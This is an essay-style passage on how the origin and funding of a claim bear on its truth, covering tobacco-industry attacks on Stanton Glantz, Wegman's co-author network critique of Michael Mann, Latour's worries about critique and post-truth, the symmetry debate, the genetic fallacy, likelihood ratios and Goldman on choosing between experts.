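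That August the *National Review* published an article calling the grant a "gross abuse of bureaucratic authority". The magazine identified its author, Thomas DiLorenzo, only as a professor of economics, although he had worked on several tobacco-funded projects. The same month his co-author James Bennett billed R.J. Reynolds $150,000 for their work on *CancerScam*, a book claiming that Glantz was "getting rich" by using taxpayers' money for lobbying. This was a social-origin argument about money, made by writers whom a cigarette company was funding. Cigarette companies had been lobbying to stop the grant, and the House of Representatives had backed an attempt to do so before the article appeared. The next year the National Cancer Institute dropped the part of the grant that covered political donations, and the American Cancer Society paid for that work instead.

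One editor handled an attack of this kind well. Glantz and Lisa Smith had reported in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1994 that smoking bans had no significant effect on restaurants' takings. In 1997 the National Smokers Alliance, which Philip Morris financed, paid the economist Michael Evans $10,000 for a critique and asked the journal to reopen the question. The editor, Mervyn Susser, sent the critique to reviewers rather than rejecting it because of its funding. After reading their reports, he wrote that it contained "scientifically inadmissible manipulations of data". Glantz and Smith published small corrections that did not change their result. That July, a new group called Californians for Scientific Integrity, which the Alliance's president had organised, sued Glantz's university. A court dismissed the case in November.

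Glantz helped to write this account of his own persecution, and he and Landman admit that this leaves them open to a charge of bias. The invoices don't depend on his word, although another researcher might have chosen different ones. James Enstrom, who had himself taken tobacco money for research on second-hand smoke, accuses Glantz in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* of a campaign of false statements and describes him as a long-time activist whose goal is a society free of smokers. The description is fair enough, since Glantz did campaign against smoking for decades, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about heart disease.

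### The map of Michael Mann's co-authors

The best-known use of network analysis against scientists concerned the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and extended in 1999. They used natural records such as tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. The line stays fairly level for hundreds of years, then rises steeply in the twentieth century. In 2005 Joe Barton, a Republican congressman from Texas who chaired the House energy committee, asked the statistician Edward Wegman to assess the work.

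Wegman's report of July 2006 made two separate criticisms, one of them statistical. Mann and his colleagues had used a standard technique for finding the main pattern in a large set of records, but measured each record against its average for recent decades instead of its average for the whole period. This exaggerated the importance of any record with a late upward bend. Wegman explained in *Response of Dr. Edward Wegman to Questions Posed*, his written answers to a sceptical member of Congress, that one record of that shape could overwhelm 69 others that contained only noise. Any competent statistician could check this claim, and it was correct. A National Research Council committee, which reported the same summer, agreed that the method was poor. But it found that the mistake made little difference to the reconstructed temperatures, although it had less confidence in those from before 1600.

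The other criticism was about Mann's colleagues. Wegman's team mapped which scientists had written papers together and looked for cliques, the mathematical term for groups in which every member is connected to every other. They found several, most of which included Mann, and suggested that scientists so closely linked might be refereeing each other's papers too leniently.

The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2011), pointed out in *Adventures in social network analysis* that they had built the map by starting with Mann, so their main result was only that Mann had written papers with his co-authors. Nobody else could have come out at the centre. The choice also explains the cliques. Suppose the map contains only Mann and his co-authors. Mann is connected to everyone else on it, so he can be added to any group whose members are all connected to one another. A clique must include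 everyone who can be added in this way, so every clique includes Mann.

Co-authorship also produces cliques wherever people work in teams. A paper with k authors creates k(k − 1)/2 connections, so eight co-authors form a clique with 28 connections, even if some of them have never met. Researchers who reconstruct past climates need specialists in tree rings, corals and ice cores, and often publish in large groups.

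Wegman defended his analysis by drawing a second map, of his own 101 co-authors on about 200 publications. It had very few cliques. Both maps started from one man, so the comparison avoids part of Quiggin's objection, and the maps did differ. Wegman said this was because most of his co-authors were younger people he had mentored, whereas Mann worked with several established groups in what Wegman called an "entrepreneurial" style. If a professor writes each paper with one student, and the students never write with each other, the map links every student to the professor but none to each other.

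But a difference in working habits doesn't show a difference in how strictly anyone reviewed the papers. It isn't obvious which style should worry us more, because a student depends on the professor's goodwill and may be slower than a colleague at another university to tell him he is wrong. One statistician is also a poor comparison for a climate scientist. Wegman would have needed maps for other people in Mann's field, or in other fields that rely on teams.

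The step from the map to peer review is the weakest part of Wegman's argument. The map shows who wrote papers together, not who refereed them. Wegman conceded that he could neither prove nor disprove that members of a clique had reviewed one another, because referees are usually anonymous. He relied instead on the "exceptionally strong intuition" that 38 years in scientific publishing had given him. He was asking Congress to distrust Mann's referees on the basis of his own professional standing. His general point, that a small specialism has few referees to choose from and that they may be sympathetic, is plausible. Journal editors could use their records to test whether papers refereed by former co-authors were accepted more easily or contained more mistakes.

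Wegman, Yasmin Said and two others turned the network study into an article for the journal *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis*. They presented the link between co-authorship and lax reviewing as a conjecture in the abstract, which Retraction Watch quotes. Kathleen Carley, a specialist in network analysis, told *USA Today* that they had provided no data to support it, according to *Shhh! The story that 'sceptics' don't want you to read* (2011), a post from CCCEP, a British climate policy research centre.

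In 2011 the journal retracted the article for a different reason. It contained passages from other people's work, including Wikipedia, without proper credit. Wegman denied plagiarism and blamed a graduate student. One committee at his university later reprimanded him, and another found no misconduct. The article had warned about careless peer review, and the journal had accepted it six days after receiving it. John Mashey, a computer scientist who investigated Wegman's report, commented under John Q's post that the median time for papers in the same issue was 204 days.

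Wegman's criticism of the statistics was as sound after the retraction as before it, because the copied paragraphs about the history of network analysis had no bearing on the tree-ring calculations. The argument from the map was already unsound in 2006, for reasons unrelated to the copying. Many people nevertheless treated the retraction as the refutation, and CCCEP declared that it had "fatally undermined" the credibility of the whole Wegman report. People who dismissed the entire report because of the copying were judging a claim by its source, much as Wegman had done with Mann.

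### The charge that climate scientists follow the grants

Opponents of climate policy often say that climate scientists exaggerate warming because alarm brings in grants. DiLorenzo made much the same complaint about Glantz. Wegman gave Congress a milder version that doesn't require anyone to lie. In his experience, researchers who stay close to the consensus are more likely to win grants and get published, because reviewers like work that resembles their own.

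This is a fair criticism of how science is funded, and grants probably do influence which questions people study, but it doesn't explain the consensus. Reviewers who favour familiar ideas will protect whatever the field already believes. In the early twentieth century most scientists doubted that burning coal could noticeably warm the planet, so such reviewers would have helped to keep that opinion in place, and something else must have changed later scientists' minds.

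The cruder version of the charge doesn't fit scientists' incentives well. Most grant money goes to students, equipment and travel, and American professors usually draw a university salary whatever their results, though some researchers live entirely on grants. A scientist who wants money for more research also does better to say that the question is open than to claim certainty. Cigarette companies spent decades saying that the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer was open.

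The best reply is that researchers with other funders reached the same conclusion. Exxon's scientists, whose employer would have preferred a different answer, forecast about the same warming as university researchers. The physicist Richard Muller distrusted the published temperature records and set up a project at Berkeley to check them, partly with money from Charles Koch's foundation. By 2012 he had announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it. If government grants had been producing the result, researchers funded by oil money should not have found it too.

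### What differed between the cases

Berger, DiLorenzo and Wegman argued in the same way as the historians. They identified a group, found what bound it together, and suggested that its members' agreement was worth less than it looked. If that way of arguing were enough to discredit a claim, the link between second-hand smoke and heart disease would have fallen along with the tobacco industry's denials. The differences lie in the details of each case:

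- The historians wanted to explain why people doubted findings that several independent kinds of evidence already supported. Berger and DiLorenzo wrote about the campaigners and their funding, and left the medical studies alone.
- The cigarette companies' files showed that their own scientists privately accepted what the companies publicly denied. The opponents of Glantz and Mann searched hard for something similar. They got hold of Glantz's grant papers under freedom of information law, and his university had to hand over evidence in the lawsuit. In 2009 somebody released more than a thousand of climate scientists' private emails without permission. Some of the emails were embarrassing, but nobody found a scientist admitting that the smoke was harmless or that the planet wasn't warming.
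- The industry concealed many of its payments. Mann's ties were printed at the top of his papers, and Glantz's grant was a matter of public record. The European Environment Agency advises people who meet a controversy about risk to investigate where it comes from, and adds that they can do so only if interest groups disclose their part in it.
- Farrell compared contrarian organisations that had taken corporate money with others that had not, and he might have found no difference. Wegman's map of Mann's co-authors could only have put Mann at the centre.

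These differences are not absolute. Oreskes and Conway chose their four physicists because the men had joined several disputes, so they were bound to find some pattern. Berger disclosed his tie at least once, and Holcomb raised a proper scientific objection.

Most people at the time could not have known about the hidden payments. In July 1995 *Technopolitics*, a public television programme that Philip Morris supported, devoted its half-hour to Glantz's grant, with DiLorenzo as a guest. Viewers had no way to know about DiLorenzo's connections with the tobacco industry.

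## Did sociological critique of science arm the doubt-mongers?

The sociologist Peter Berger knowingly helped the cigarette companies for pay. In 2003 Bruno Latour began to worry about help that was unpaid and unintended. He was a founder of science studies, the academic field that examines how scientists work and reach agreement, and he wondered whether people who denied global warming had borrowed its arguments.

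### The Luntz memo

In March 2003 a *New York Times* editorial quoted a memo in which Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, admitted that "the scientific debate is closing against us". Luntz warned that voters would change their minds about global warming if they came to think scientists had settled the matter, and he advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour (2004) found this advice uncomfortably familiar in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, an essay that began as a lecture at Stanford three weeks after the editorial.

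He too had spent years drawing attention to the lack of certainty in the making of scientific facts. He had wanted to free the public from claims that experts presented too early as facts of nature. By 2003 he feared the opposite, that people would dismiss sound evidence as somebody's ideology. Universities were still teaching students that nobody has unbiased access to the truth, he wrote, while "dangerous extremists are using the very same argument of social construction" against evidence that could save lives.

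Conspiracy theories also worried Latour. A book claiming that no plane had hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 had become a bestseller, and a neighbour in his village thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States. He thought conspiracy theories and popular versions of social criticism both start by disbelieving what people say about their own motives, then explain events by powerful hidden forces. These forces are society or capitalism in academic work and a few greedy men in conspiracy theories. He granted that conspiracy theories absurdly distorted scholars' arguments, but wrote that "these are our weapons nonetheless".

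The likeness is real, but it doesn't show that the neighbour got his suspicions from sociologists. People blamed hidden plotters for their troubles long before anyone studied laboratories, and Latour says in a footnote that conspiracy theories have always existed. He thought the new feature was how much scientific proof they claimed to imitate, which suggests that conspiracy theorists were copying scientists rather than sociologists.

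Latour also accused critics of using their method selectively. A critic explains a believer's god as a projection of the believer's wishes, then explains the believer's behaviour by economics or genetics, without asking how economists or geneticists arrived at their facts. The critic always wins, as long as he never applies the method to anything he values himself. Thomas DiLorenzo's attack on Stanton Glantz's grant fits this description, since his article did not mention his own tobacco money.

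Latour's remedy was to stay critical but move closer to the facts. He wanted scholars to study "matters of concern", meaning a fact along with everything people have to bring together to maintain it. One of his examples was the space shuttle *Columbia*, which most people had taken for granted as a finished object until it broke up in February 2003. Searchers then collected the debris in a large hall, where anyone could see how many things each flight had depended on. Latour wanted critics to show the same about objects and facts that still hold together. He argued that anything people have constructed is fragile and needs care.

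This attitude is attractive, but it gives little help to a voter who has just heard one of Luntz's talking points. A false claim can also have laboratories, institutions and money behind it, and the Tobacco Industry Research Committee had plenty of all three.

### Did Latour recant?

Latour wrote in the essay that he was not trying "to regret what I have done" or to swear off constructivism, and he compared himself to an officer checking whether old equipment suits new threats. Many readers nonetheless remember the essay as a recantation. *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas*, for example, counts Latour among left-wing scholars who are reckoning with the possibility that their work enabled climate denial and Donald Trump.

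He did admit he had been wrong to believe that the only way to criticise facts was to turn away from them and study the conditions that made them possible. He changed his mind about how to criticise science but still held that scientists construct facts. He denied that science studies had explained those facts by social causes, saying that he and his colleagues had tried at first but their methods failed on objects as solid as gravitation.

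The philosopher Raphael Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, finds Latour's confession slippery because it begins with what "we" did wrong, then blames other French intellectuals such as Jean Baudrillard, and ends by blaming the people who stole the tools of critique. That is a fair description, but Latour could reasonably accept some of the blame and still think others deserve more.

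Latour later wrote two books about the politics of climate change, and some of his scientist friends concluded that he had at last come to believe in facts. "It is not I who have changed", he answered in a note to the first book, *Face à Gaïa* (2015). He said the scientists had come under attack and had discovered how badly the traditional philosophy of science protected them.

Philippe Stamenkovic (2019), in *The contradictions and dangers of Bruno Latour's conception of climate science*, takes that answer as a sign that Latour never resolved a contradiction. Latour called the human origin of climate change one of the best documented findings available to anyone who has to act. But he also wrote that "objective" means only "robust enough to resist objections", and had once claimed that the tuberculosis bacillus had "no real existence" before Robert Koch identified it. Stamenkovic argues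 that if objectivity is only resistance to objections, a climate contrarian has just attracted fewer allies than the climatologists and isn't mistaken about the atmosphere.

Suppose the cigarette companies had hired or silenced every critical doctor. Their claim would have survived every objection, and smokers would still have died. Latour could reply that objections don't come only from people, since in his philosophy things take part in disputes too, and the tumours would have kept appearing. But this reply works only because the tumours appear no matter what anyone says, which is what Stamenkovic means by a reality independent of us.

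Stamenkovic also objects on practical grounds to Latour's advice that climate scientists admit they have a politics and stop talking as if they had no particular standpoint. He thinks this would confirm what contrarians already say about them, and he points out that American trust in climate scientists fell after the release of their private emails in 2009. The emails are a poor test of Latour's advice, however, because they were released without permission and contrarians presented them as proof of fraud. Scientists who explained their working habits openly might get a different reception. Stamenkovic is also hostile to Latour, whose writing he calls "pseudo-profound bullshit", though he concedes that Latour's passage on the emails seems balanced.

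### Where the contrarians got their arguments

Latour said he was offering "not exactly facts" but small clues and nagging doubts, and he did not try to show that any contrarian had read a sociologist. In *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, Michael Lynch (2017) asked whether any causal chain leads from science and technology studies (STS) to the tactics of climate sceptics or believers in intelligent design, and he evidently doubted that one does.

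Sociologists of science can't have taught the cigarette companies their strategy of promoting doubt, because the companies had been using it for more than twenty years when David Bloor published the symmetry principle in 1976. The companies adopted the strategy in 1953 and 1954, and a Brown & Williamson official wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969. Latour and Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* came out in 1979.

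Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, trace American quarrels of this kind to an older and more ordinary origin. During the New Deal of the 1930s the government created many expert agencies, and businesses feared that officials who controlled the information would harm their interests. Their lobbying led to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which allowed courts to review agencies' decisions. Anyone who disliked a regulation could now dispute the facts behind it in court, and groups across the political spectrum did so. When regulation expanded in the 1970s, companies began to complain of "junk science". This history explains why Americans fight over facts so often, but it doesn't rule out a later contribution from sociologists.

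The content of the arguments is better evidence than the dates. Luntz told Republicans to say that the evidence was incomplete, which implies that complete evidence would settle the question. He did not claim that scientists construct facts. Sergio Sismondo (2017), in *Post-truth?*, notices the same thing about Scott Pruitt, Trump's choice to run the Environmental Protection Agency, whose official position was that there was not yet enough evidence that human activity is changing the climate. Pruitt was asking for a very high standard of proof.

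A constructivist could not consistently demand that we wait for facts free of negotiation and judgement, because on the constructivist view there are none. The cigarette companies and Luntz relied on an idealised picture of science in which real knowledge is certain and everything else is opinion. The reaction to the climate scientists' emails depended on the same picture. Latour mocked contrarians for thinking that they could discredit the science by revealing that men and women had produced it. Readers of *Laboratory Life* would already have known that scientists argue, bargain and lose their tempers.

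There is some evidence on the other side. *Ignorance Production and Corporate Science* (Danelon 2015) quotes Robert Proctor, who had seen much of the industry's work, as writing in 1995 that "it is not just the righteous" who have recognised scientific facts as social constructs. He meant that companies understood how social arrangements shape what people know. This describes the Plaza Hotel plan reasonably well, but the companies could have learned it from public relations firms. Sassower goes further and writes that corporate lawyers "redeployed" criticisms made in science studies, such as the appeal to uncertainty and the difference between correlation and cause. But statisticians had known about that difference for generations, and one of them, Ronald Fisher, used it against the smoking studies in the 1950s.

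Berger's case shows that an industry could use a sociologist, but he wrote about the campaigners, not the medical evidence. Edward Wegman's map of Michael Mann's co-authors comes closer to what Latour feared, because it used scientists' social relations to cast doubt on their results. But its methods came from network analysis, and its argument did not depend on the view that scientists construct facts.

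The strongest example is Steve Fuller, a philosopher and sociologist of science at the University of Warwick, who testified in federal court in 2005 for the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania. The board had required schools to tell biology pupils about intelligent design, the claim, rejected by biologists, that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. Fuller used ideas from his field to argue that intelligent design counted as science and that the scientific establishment made it hard for radical new ideas to get a hearing.

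But Fuller did not give the movement its arguments, which its leaders had been publishing since the early 1990s, and the Dover board adopted its policy before he was involved. He doesn't seem to have helped the movement much either. Judge John Jones ruled against the board that December. In concluding that intelligent design wasn't science, he cited Fuller's agreement that it aspired to change the ground rules of science.

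The influence of academic theory outside universities is easier to find beyond the sociology of science. Mike Cernovich, a pro-Trump social media activist, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he had read postmodernist theory in college. If everything is a narrative, he reasoned, people need alternatives to the dominant one. This is direct testimony, but it comes from one man who may have been teasing his interviewer, and he was talking about literary and cultural theory.

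*Science Studies and its Mea Culpas* finds no evidence of a direct causal link between science studies and post-truth politics, or even an incidental one. But it endorses a worry raised in the 1990s by the physicist Alan Sokal, who had tricked the journal *Social Text* into publishing a hoax article. Sokal, himself on the left, thought science studies would make the left less able to answer the right's attacks on science. Latour's essay gives this some support, since he admits in it that calling global warming a plain fact burns his tongue. A scholar who finds that hard to say can't effectively answer Luntz. But Proctor, Oreskes and Conway all came from the neighbouring field of the history of science, and few academics have done more to expose the contrarians.

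### The quarrel over symmetry

After the Brexit vote and Trump's victory in 2016, Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year, defining it as describing circumstances in which objective facts influence public opinion less than emotion and personal belief. Fuller gladly credited science studies with post-truth. He argued that it was the symmetry principle applied to everything and that the field should acknowledge having produced it. Several scholars debated this in *Social Studies of Science* in 2017.

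Sismondo, who edited the journal, thought Fuller was wrong, and wrote that a "Twitter account alone does not make what we have been calling knowledge". Sociologists of science often say of an accepted fact that "it could be otherwise", but they very rarely mean that it could *easily* be otherwise. Their case studies show that knowledge takes equipment, effort, ingenuity and ways of checking, and a different result would have needed these too.

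Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, replied that Sismondo was rewriting the history of the field. They argued that the logic of symmetry "invites exactly the scepticism about experts" that had come to dominate politics, whatever its inventors intended and whether or not it had any effect. By showing that scientific and political work are hard to tell apart, they said, science studies had opened science to democratic politics of every kind, including that of the radical right. They also rejected Sismondo's appeal to effort, since propaganda is hard work too. The tobacco industry's long campaign supports this objection, so effort alone can't distinguish knowledge from its imitations.

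Collins and his co-authors made their best argument by asking other scholars of science why, if science is only another form of politics, they are horrified to learn that tobacco and oil companies pay for a counterfeit controversy. People with no idea of good science would merely oppose the companies, as they might oppose a rival party. The horror shows that these scholars already think real expertise exists. Collins and his co-authors therefore suggested that sociologists use their knowledge of how to recognise experts and how far those experts agree. They did not claim that this would reveal the eventual scientific truth, but governments have to make decisions before that is known.

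Lynch thought that both Fuller and Collins had misunderstood symmetry. Bloor had proposed it only as a rule for explaining beliefs, and a sociologist who follows it sets aside her opinion about who was right without giving it up. She can say that a dispute could have ended differently without implying that it should have, or that the losers were correct. If many scholars do read symmetry as an attack on established science, Lynch wrote, then the misunderstanding is widespread in the field. He called it "the height of hubris" for the field to claim responsibility for manufactured controversies.

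Lynch is right about what Bloor proposed, but a principle can have effects that its author didn't intend. Johan Söderberg points out that treating all sides of a scientific controversy alike strengthens the weakest. If a sociologist gives equal space and courtesy to the thousands of climatologists who accept human-caused warming and to the handful of contrarians, a reader could easily think the sides are evenly matched, even if the sociologist has no wish to help the contrarians. Newspaper stories about smoking had the same effect when they quoted Clarence Little.

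Jasanoff and Simmet objected to the term "post-truth" because it implies that politics once rested on agreed facts. In their view, disputes over public facts have always also been disputes about values, including whose experience counts and what the state may do. They wanted governments to explain who produced the facts behind a policy, which concerns those people were responding to, and what chance others had to object. Their view of disputes fits the climate case in part, since many contrarians cared most about regulation, but it is a rather poor fit for the question of whether smoking causes cancer.

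*Post-truth, Anti-science, and the Science Wars* (published online in May 2026) reports that critics still accuse science studies of fostering a post-truth climate.

### Can a historian of doubt be symmetrical?

Most of the 2017 exchange concerned whether symmetry helps contrarians, but the principle also causes trouble for the historians who exposed them. In *Tensions in agnotology*, Manuela Fernández Pinto (2015) argues that scholars who study commercially produced ignorance hold implicit commitments about how science ought to work that are in tension with their descriptions of how ignorance comes about. She concludes that agnotology needs an explicit account of what is wrong with research that produces ignorance.

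A historian who calls the public's uncertainty about smoking "ignorance" must already believe that smoking causes cancer, and one who calls a doubt "manufactured" is contrasting it with honest doubt. Symmetry forbids historians to build either judgement into their explanations. William Lynch, who partly opposes Michael Lynch's argument, complains in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?* that symmetry has ruled out the criticism of ideology altogether.

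Bloor's own view removes part of the problem, because he held that explaining a belief does not refute it. He applied this rule to himself, because if a social explanation were enough to discredit a belief, sociologists could discredit sociology. A historian can therefore accept the medical evidence and still give a social explanation of why doctors accepted it. Danelon similarly argues that agnotologists can regard science as full of values without denying that it is objective.

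Some of the historians' findings don't depend on knowing who was right about the science. The tobacco files show executives saying one thing in private and another in public, and a historian with no opinion about whether smoking causes cancer could still call that deceit. She could also say that Larry Holcomb should have told the readers of *Circulation* who was paying him. This approach doesn't work for sincere contrarians. Fred Singer may have believed everything he wrote about the climate, so the complaint against him has to be that he was wrong, or that he kept repeating objections after other scientists had answered them. Judging either requires evidence about the climate itself.

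Bennett Holman (2020), in *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, argues that a central drawback of science and technology studies is that its theory of knowledge gives no grounds for identifying people who are plainly talking nonsense. Collins and his co-authors offer a partial answer, because a sociologist can find out how far the relevant experts agree without being one of them. But somebody still has to decide which experts are relevant, and the cigarette companies disputed that choice when they dismissed population studies as mere statistics.

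### Oreskes's defence of science

Naomi Oreskes took up the problem in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She accepts much of what sociologists have said, including that scientists follow no single method that guarantees the truth and are individually as prone to vanity and prejudice as other people. She thinks science is reliable, and deserves trust, because its process is social throughout. Scientists present their findings to a community of people who study the natural world for a living. These colleagues look for mistakes, and the scientists revise or abandon what fails.

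She draws on feminist philosophers of science, among them Helen Longino, to argue that a community does this better when its members differ. People who share a background tend to share assumptions, which then go unnoticed. One of her examples is the American doctor Edward Clarke, who claimed in 1873, on the basis of seven patients, that higher education damaged women's reproductive health. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practising medicine in the United States, pointed out that his evidence was thin and collected information from many more women.

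This account supplies much of what Fernández Pinto found missing. Oreskes can explain sound and unsound claims by social causes of the same general kind and still prefer some social arrangements to others. Joseph Wu submitted his work to other people's criticism when he faxed drafts of his letter about second-hand smoke to an industry law firm, but the lawyers read it on behalf of a client, while a journal's referees are supposed to look for errors whoever benefits. Oreskes's account also undercuts Luntz's advice that Republicans emphasise the lack of scientific certainty, because she never promised certainty.

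Contrarians can appeal to the same standard. Fuller told the Dover court that biologists were shutting out a dissenting view, and Wegman told Congress that climate scientists were too friendly to criticise one another. Oreskes can't dismiss such complaints just because of who makes them, since on her account a closed circle of friends would be less trustworthy. Longino answers that a community owes its critics a serious response, and that critics owe a response to the evidence against them. An outsider can sometimes check whether this has happened. Wegman endorsed the statistical objection that Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick had already raised to Mann's work. The National Research Council committee accepted their point about the method and explained why it changed the result so little.

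## When does the origin of a claim bear on whether it is true?

Naomi Oreskes explains why scientists as a community deserve trust, but a newspaper reader still has to decide which of two disagreeing doctors to believe. The reader may know little about the doctors except who employs them. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing this should affect the reader's opinion of the claims themselves.

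### The strict view

On the strict view, the origin of a claim should never bear on whether it is true. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how someone came to hold an idea, from the context of justification, which is the evidence and reasoning that support it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) gives his example of a physicist who finds a theorem in one way and presents it in another, rearranging the steps to show how the facts support it. Psychologists and historians can study how he found the theorem, but only the reasoning he presents bears on whether it is correct. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as the error of confusing the two contexts.

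The view may also have had a political purpose. Ward cites Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted a theory of knowledge that left no room for a distinction between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. If facts about who proposes a hypothesis have no bearing on whether it is valid, a scientist being Jewish is no reason to reject their theory.

*Forms of the Genetic Fallacy*, an essay that defends the strict view, grants that cultural and psychological reasons "may well justify belief, but they cannot justify truth". It is right that such reasons don't make a claim true, but the newspaper reader is asking what to believe, and a fact can be good evidence for a claim without making it true.

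A thermometer reading doesn't make the day warm. Someone who learns that the thermometer hangs above a radiator should stop relying on it, but the day may still be warm.

### Sound and unsound reasoning from origins

Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that some reasoning from origins is sound. If someone with good eyesight looks at a mat from a few feet away in daylight and comes to believe a cat is on it, we can infer from how she formed the belief that it is probably true, because people who look at nearby objects in good light are almost always right about them.

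It is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false. Klement's example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Relying on it is foolish, but it is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from it is no evidence against the belief. The origin would be evidence against the belief only if the method were wrong more often than right, which Klement calls "anti-reliable". He finds few examples, one of them a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Clarence Little was more like a toy that gives the same answer to every question than like this teenager.

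Klement also defends a reply that looks like the genetic fallacy. People sometimes argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it. A critic can fairly respond with a better explanation, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. This defeats the argument but leaves open whether the belief is true. The cigarette companies reasoned this way when they suggested that the evidence must be unclear because experts disagreed. Historians gave a better explanation of the apparent disagreement by showing how much the companies had spent to maintain it.

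Ward is more cautious. In his example, Andy says someone is watching him, and a critic concludes that nobody is, because Andy's claim arises from paranoid schizophrenia. The conclusion doesn't follow, and the argument is weak even as a rough guide, because relatives who know about the illness may well be keeping an eye on him. The critic could make the argument valid by adding that every claim arising from schizophrenia is false, but that isn't true.

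Ward defends only a modest version, in which the critic uses a claim's origin to show that some premise needs checking. His example is a drug company that pays for research and gets results that favour its product. He thinks it entirely proper to mention the funding, but as a reason to examine the methods more closely, not to decide whether the drug works. He also insists on judging case by case, and doubts that such criticism can discredit a whole tradition of inquiry.

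White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. For example, he believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. So naming the cause of a belief does not by itself criticise it. The word "just" adds the criticism by implying that the cause is not a good reason.

White also discusses a case that troubled the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen had studied at Oxford and accepted a doctrine about meaning that most philosophers of his generation trained at Harvard rejected. He suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. One explanation of the problem is that Cohen would have believed the doctrine even if it were false. But it is too severe to fault every belief that a person would hold even if it were false, because this faults all false beliefs, including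 reasonable ones. For example, a traveller may read the time from a station clock that was right for years but stopped an hour ago. Her belief is false, but she had good reason to trust the clock.

A yes-or-no test misses the difference of degree between the clock, which was very unlikely to be wrong, and Little, who was almost certain to say what he said.

### How far should a report move belief?

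The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability that a source would make a report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the source would make the same report if the claim were false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the report by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the report should change someone's mind.

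Suppose a reader thinks a product is as likely to be harmful as safe. A scientist who works for the manufacturer says "safe" with probability 0.99 if it is safe, and with probability 0.90 if it is harmful, since his job depends on it. The ratio in favour of safety is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so her belief in harm should fall only from 50% to about 48%. An independent scientist says "safe" with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is harmful. That ratio is 4.5, and her belief in harm should fall to about 18%. These probabilities are invented, but they allow a comparison of all four possible reports:

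| Report | Probability if harmful | Probability if safe | Ratio | Belief in harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company scientist says "safe" | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 for safety | 48% |
| Independent scientist says "safe" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 for safety | 18% |
| Company scientist says "harmful" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 for harm | 91% |
| Independent scientist says "harmful" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 for harm | 89% |

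Discounting a source moves the reader back towards her earlier belief, but not past it. Suppose she was 50% sure of harm, then mistook the company's scientist for an independent one and lowered her belief to 18%. When she discovers who employs him, she should raise it to 48%, but she has no reason to go above 50%. If hospital studies had already made her 90% sure, the same mistake would have lowered her belief to 67%, and the discovery should bring it back to 89%.

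A statement that a product is safe can occasionally be evidence of harm, but only if the source is more likely to make it when the product is harmful. Klement calls such a source anti-reliable. Suppose a company advertises the safety of 60% of its harmful products, because it is worried about them, and only 20% of its safe ones. A reader who thought harm and safety equally likely should be 75% confident of harm after seeing such an advertisement. A critic who argues this way has to show that the company does advertise like this, for instance by looking at how it advertises products that nobody worries about.

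A statement against its source's interest carries more weight than the same statement from anyone else. In the table, a warning from the company's scientist raises belief in harm slightly more than a warning from an independent one because, although he rarely gives a warning, he would almost never give one about a safe product. *Expert Disagreement* (2017) advises anyone looking for an expert whom sceptics will believe to "pick one who leans the other way". Richard Muller's change of mind about global warming was persuasive for this reason.

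A statement against interest is strong evidence only if we know which way the interest points. The cigarette companies' claim in court that everyone had always known the danger sounds like an admission, but it served their defence. The likelihood ratio for such a statement also depends on two small probabilities, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If the company employs a few people with grudges, the chance of hearing a false warning from one of its scientists might be 0.05 instead of 0.01. The ratio would then fall from 10 to 2, and the warning would raise belief in harm from 50% to only 67%.

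### Choosing between experts

Newspaper readers don't have a table of probabilities. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what evidence a novice, someone with no usable opinions of her own about a subject, could have for trusting one expert over another. The problem is ancient. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

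- the arguments the experts give, and how they answer each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- their credentials and what people who assess experts think of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true. She may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, but he warns that speed and polish can mislead, as they do when lawyers coach a witness.

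Interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. If two people contradict each other, only one has a reason to lie, and she has nothing else to go on, she should trust the other. Goldman adds that interests can also distort the opinions of sincere people. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of those sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations.

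Goldman also describes biases that affect a whole field. If researchers habitually exaggerated the strength of their evidence to outsiders to protect their funding, their agreement with one another would be weaker evidence than it appears. Ward's insistence on judging each case separately may therefore be too restrictive. But Goldman admits that a novice will find it hard to detect such a bias, or to weigh the accusation when it comes from experts in a rival field.

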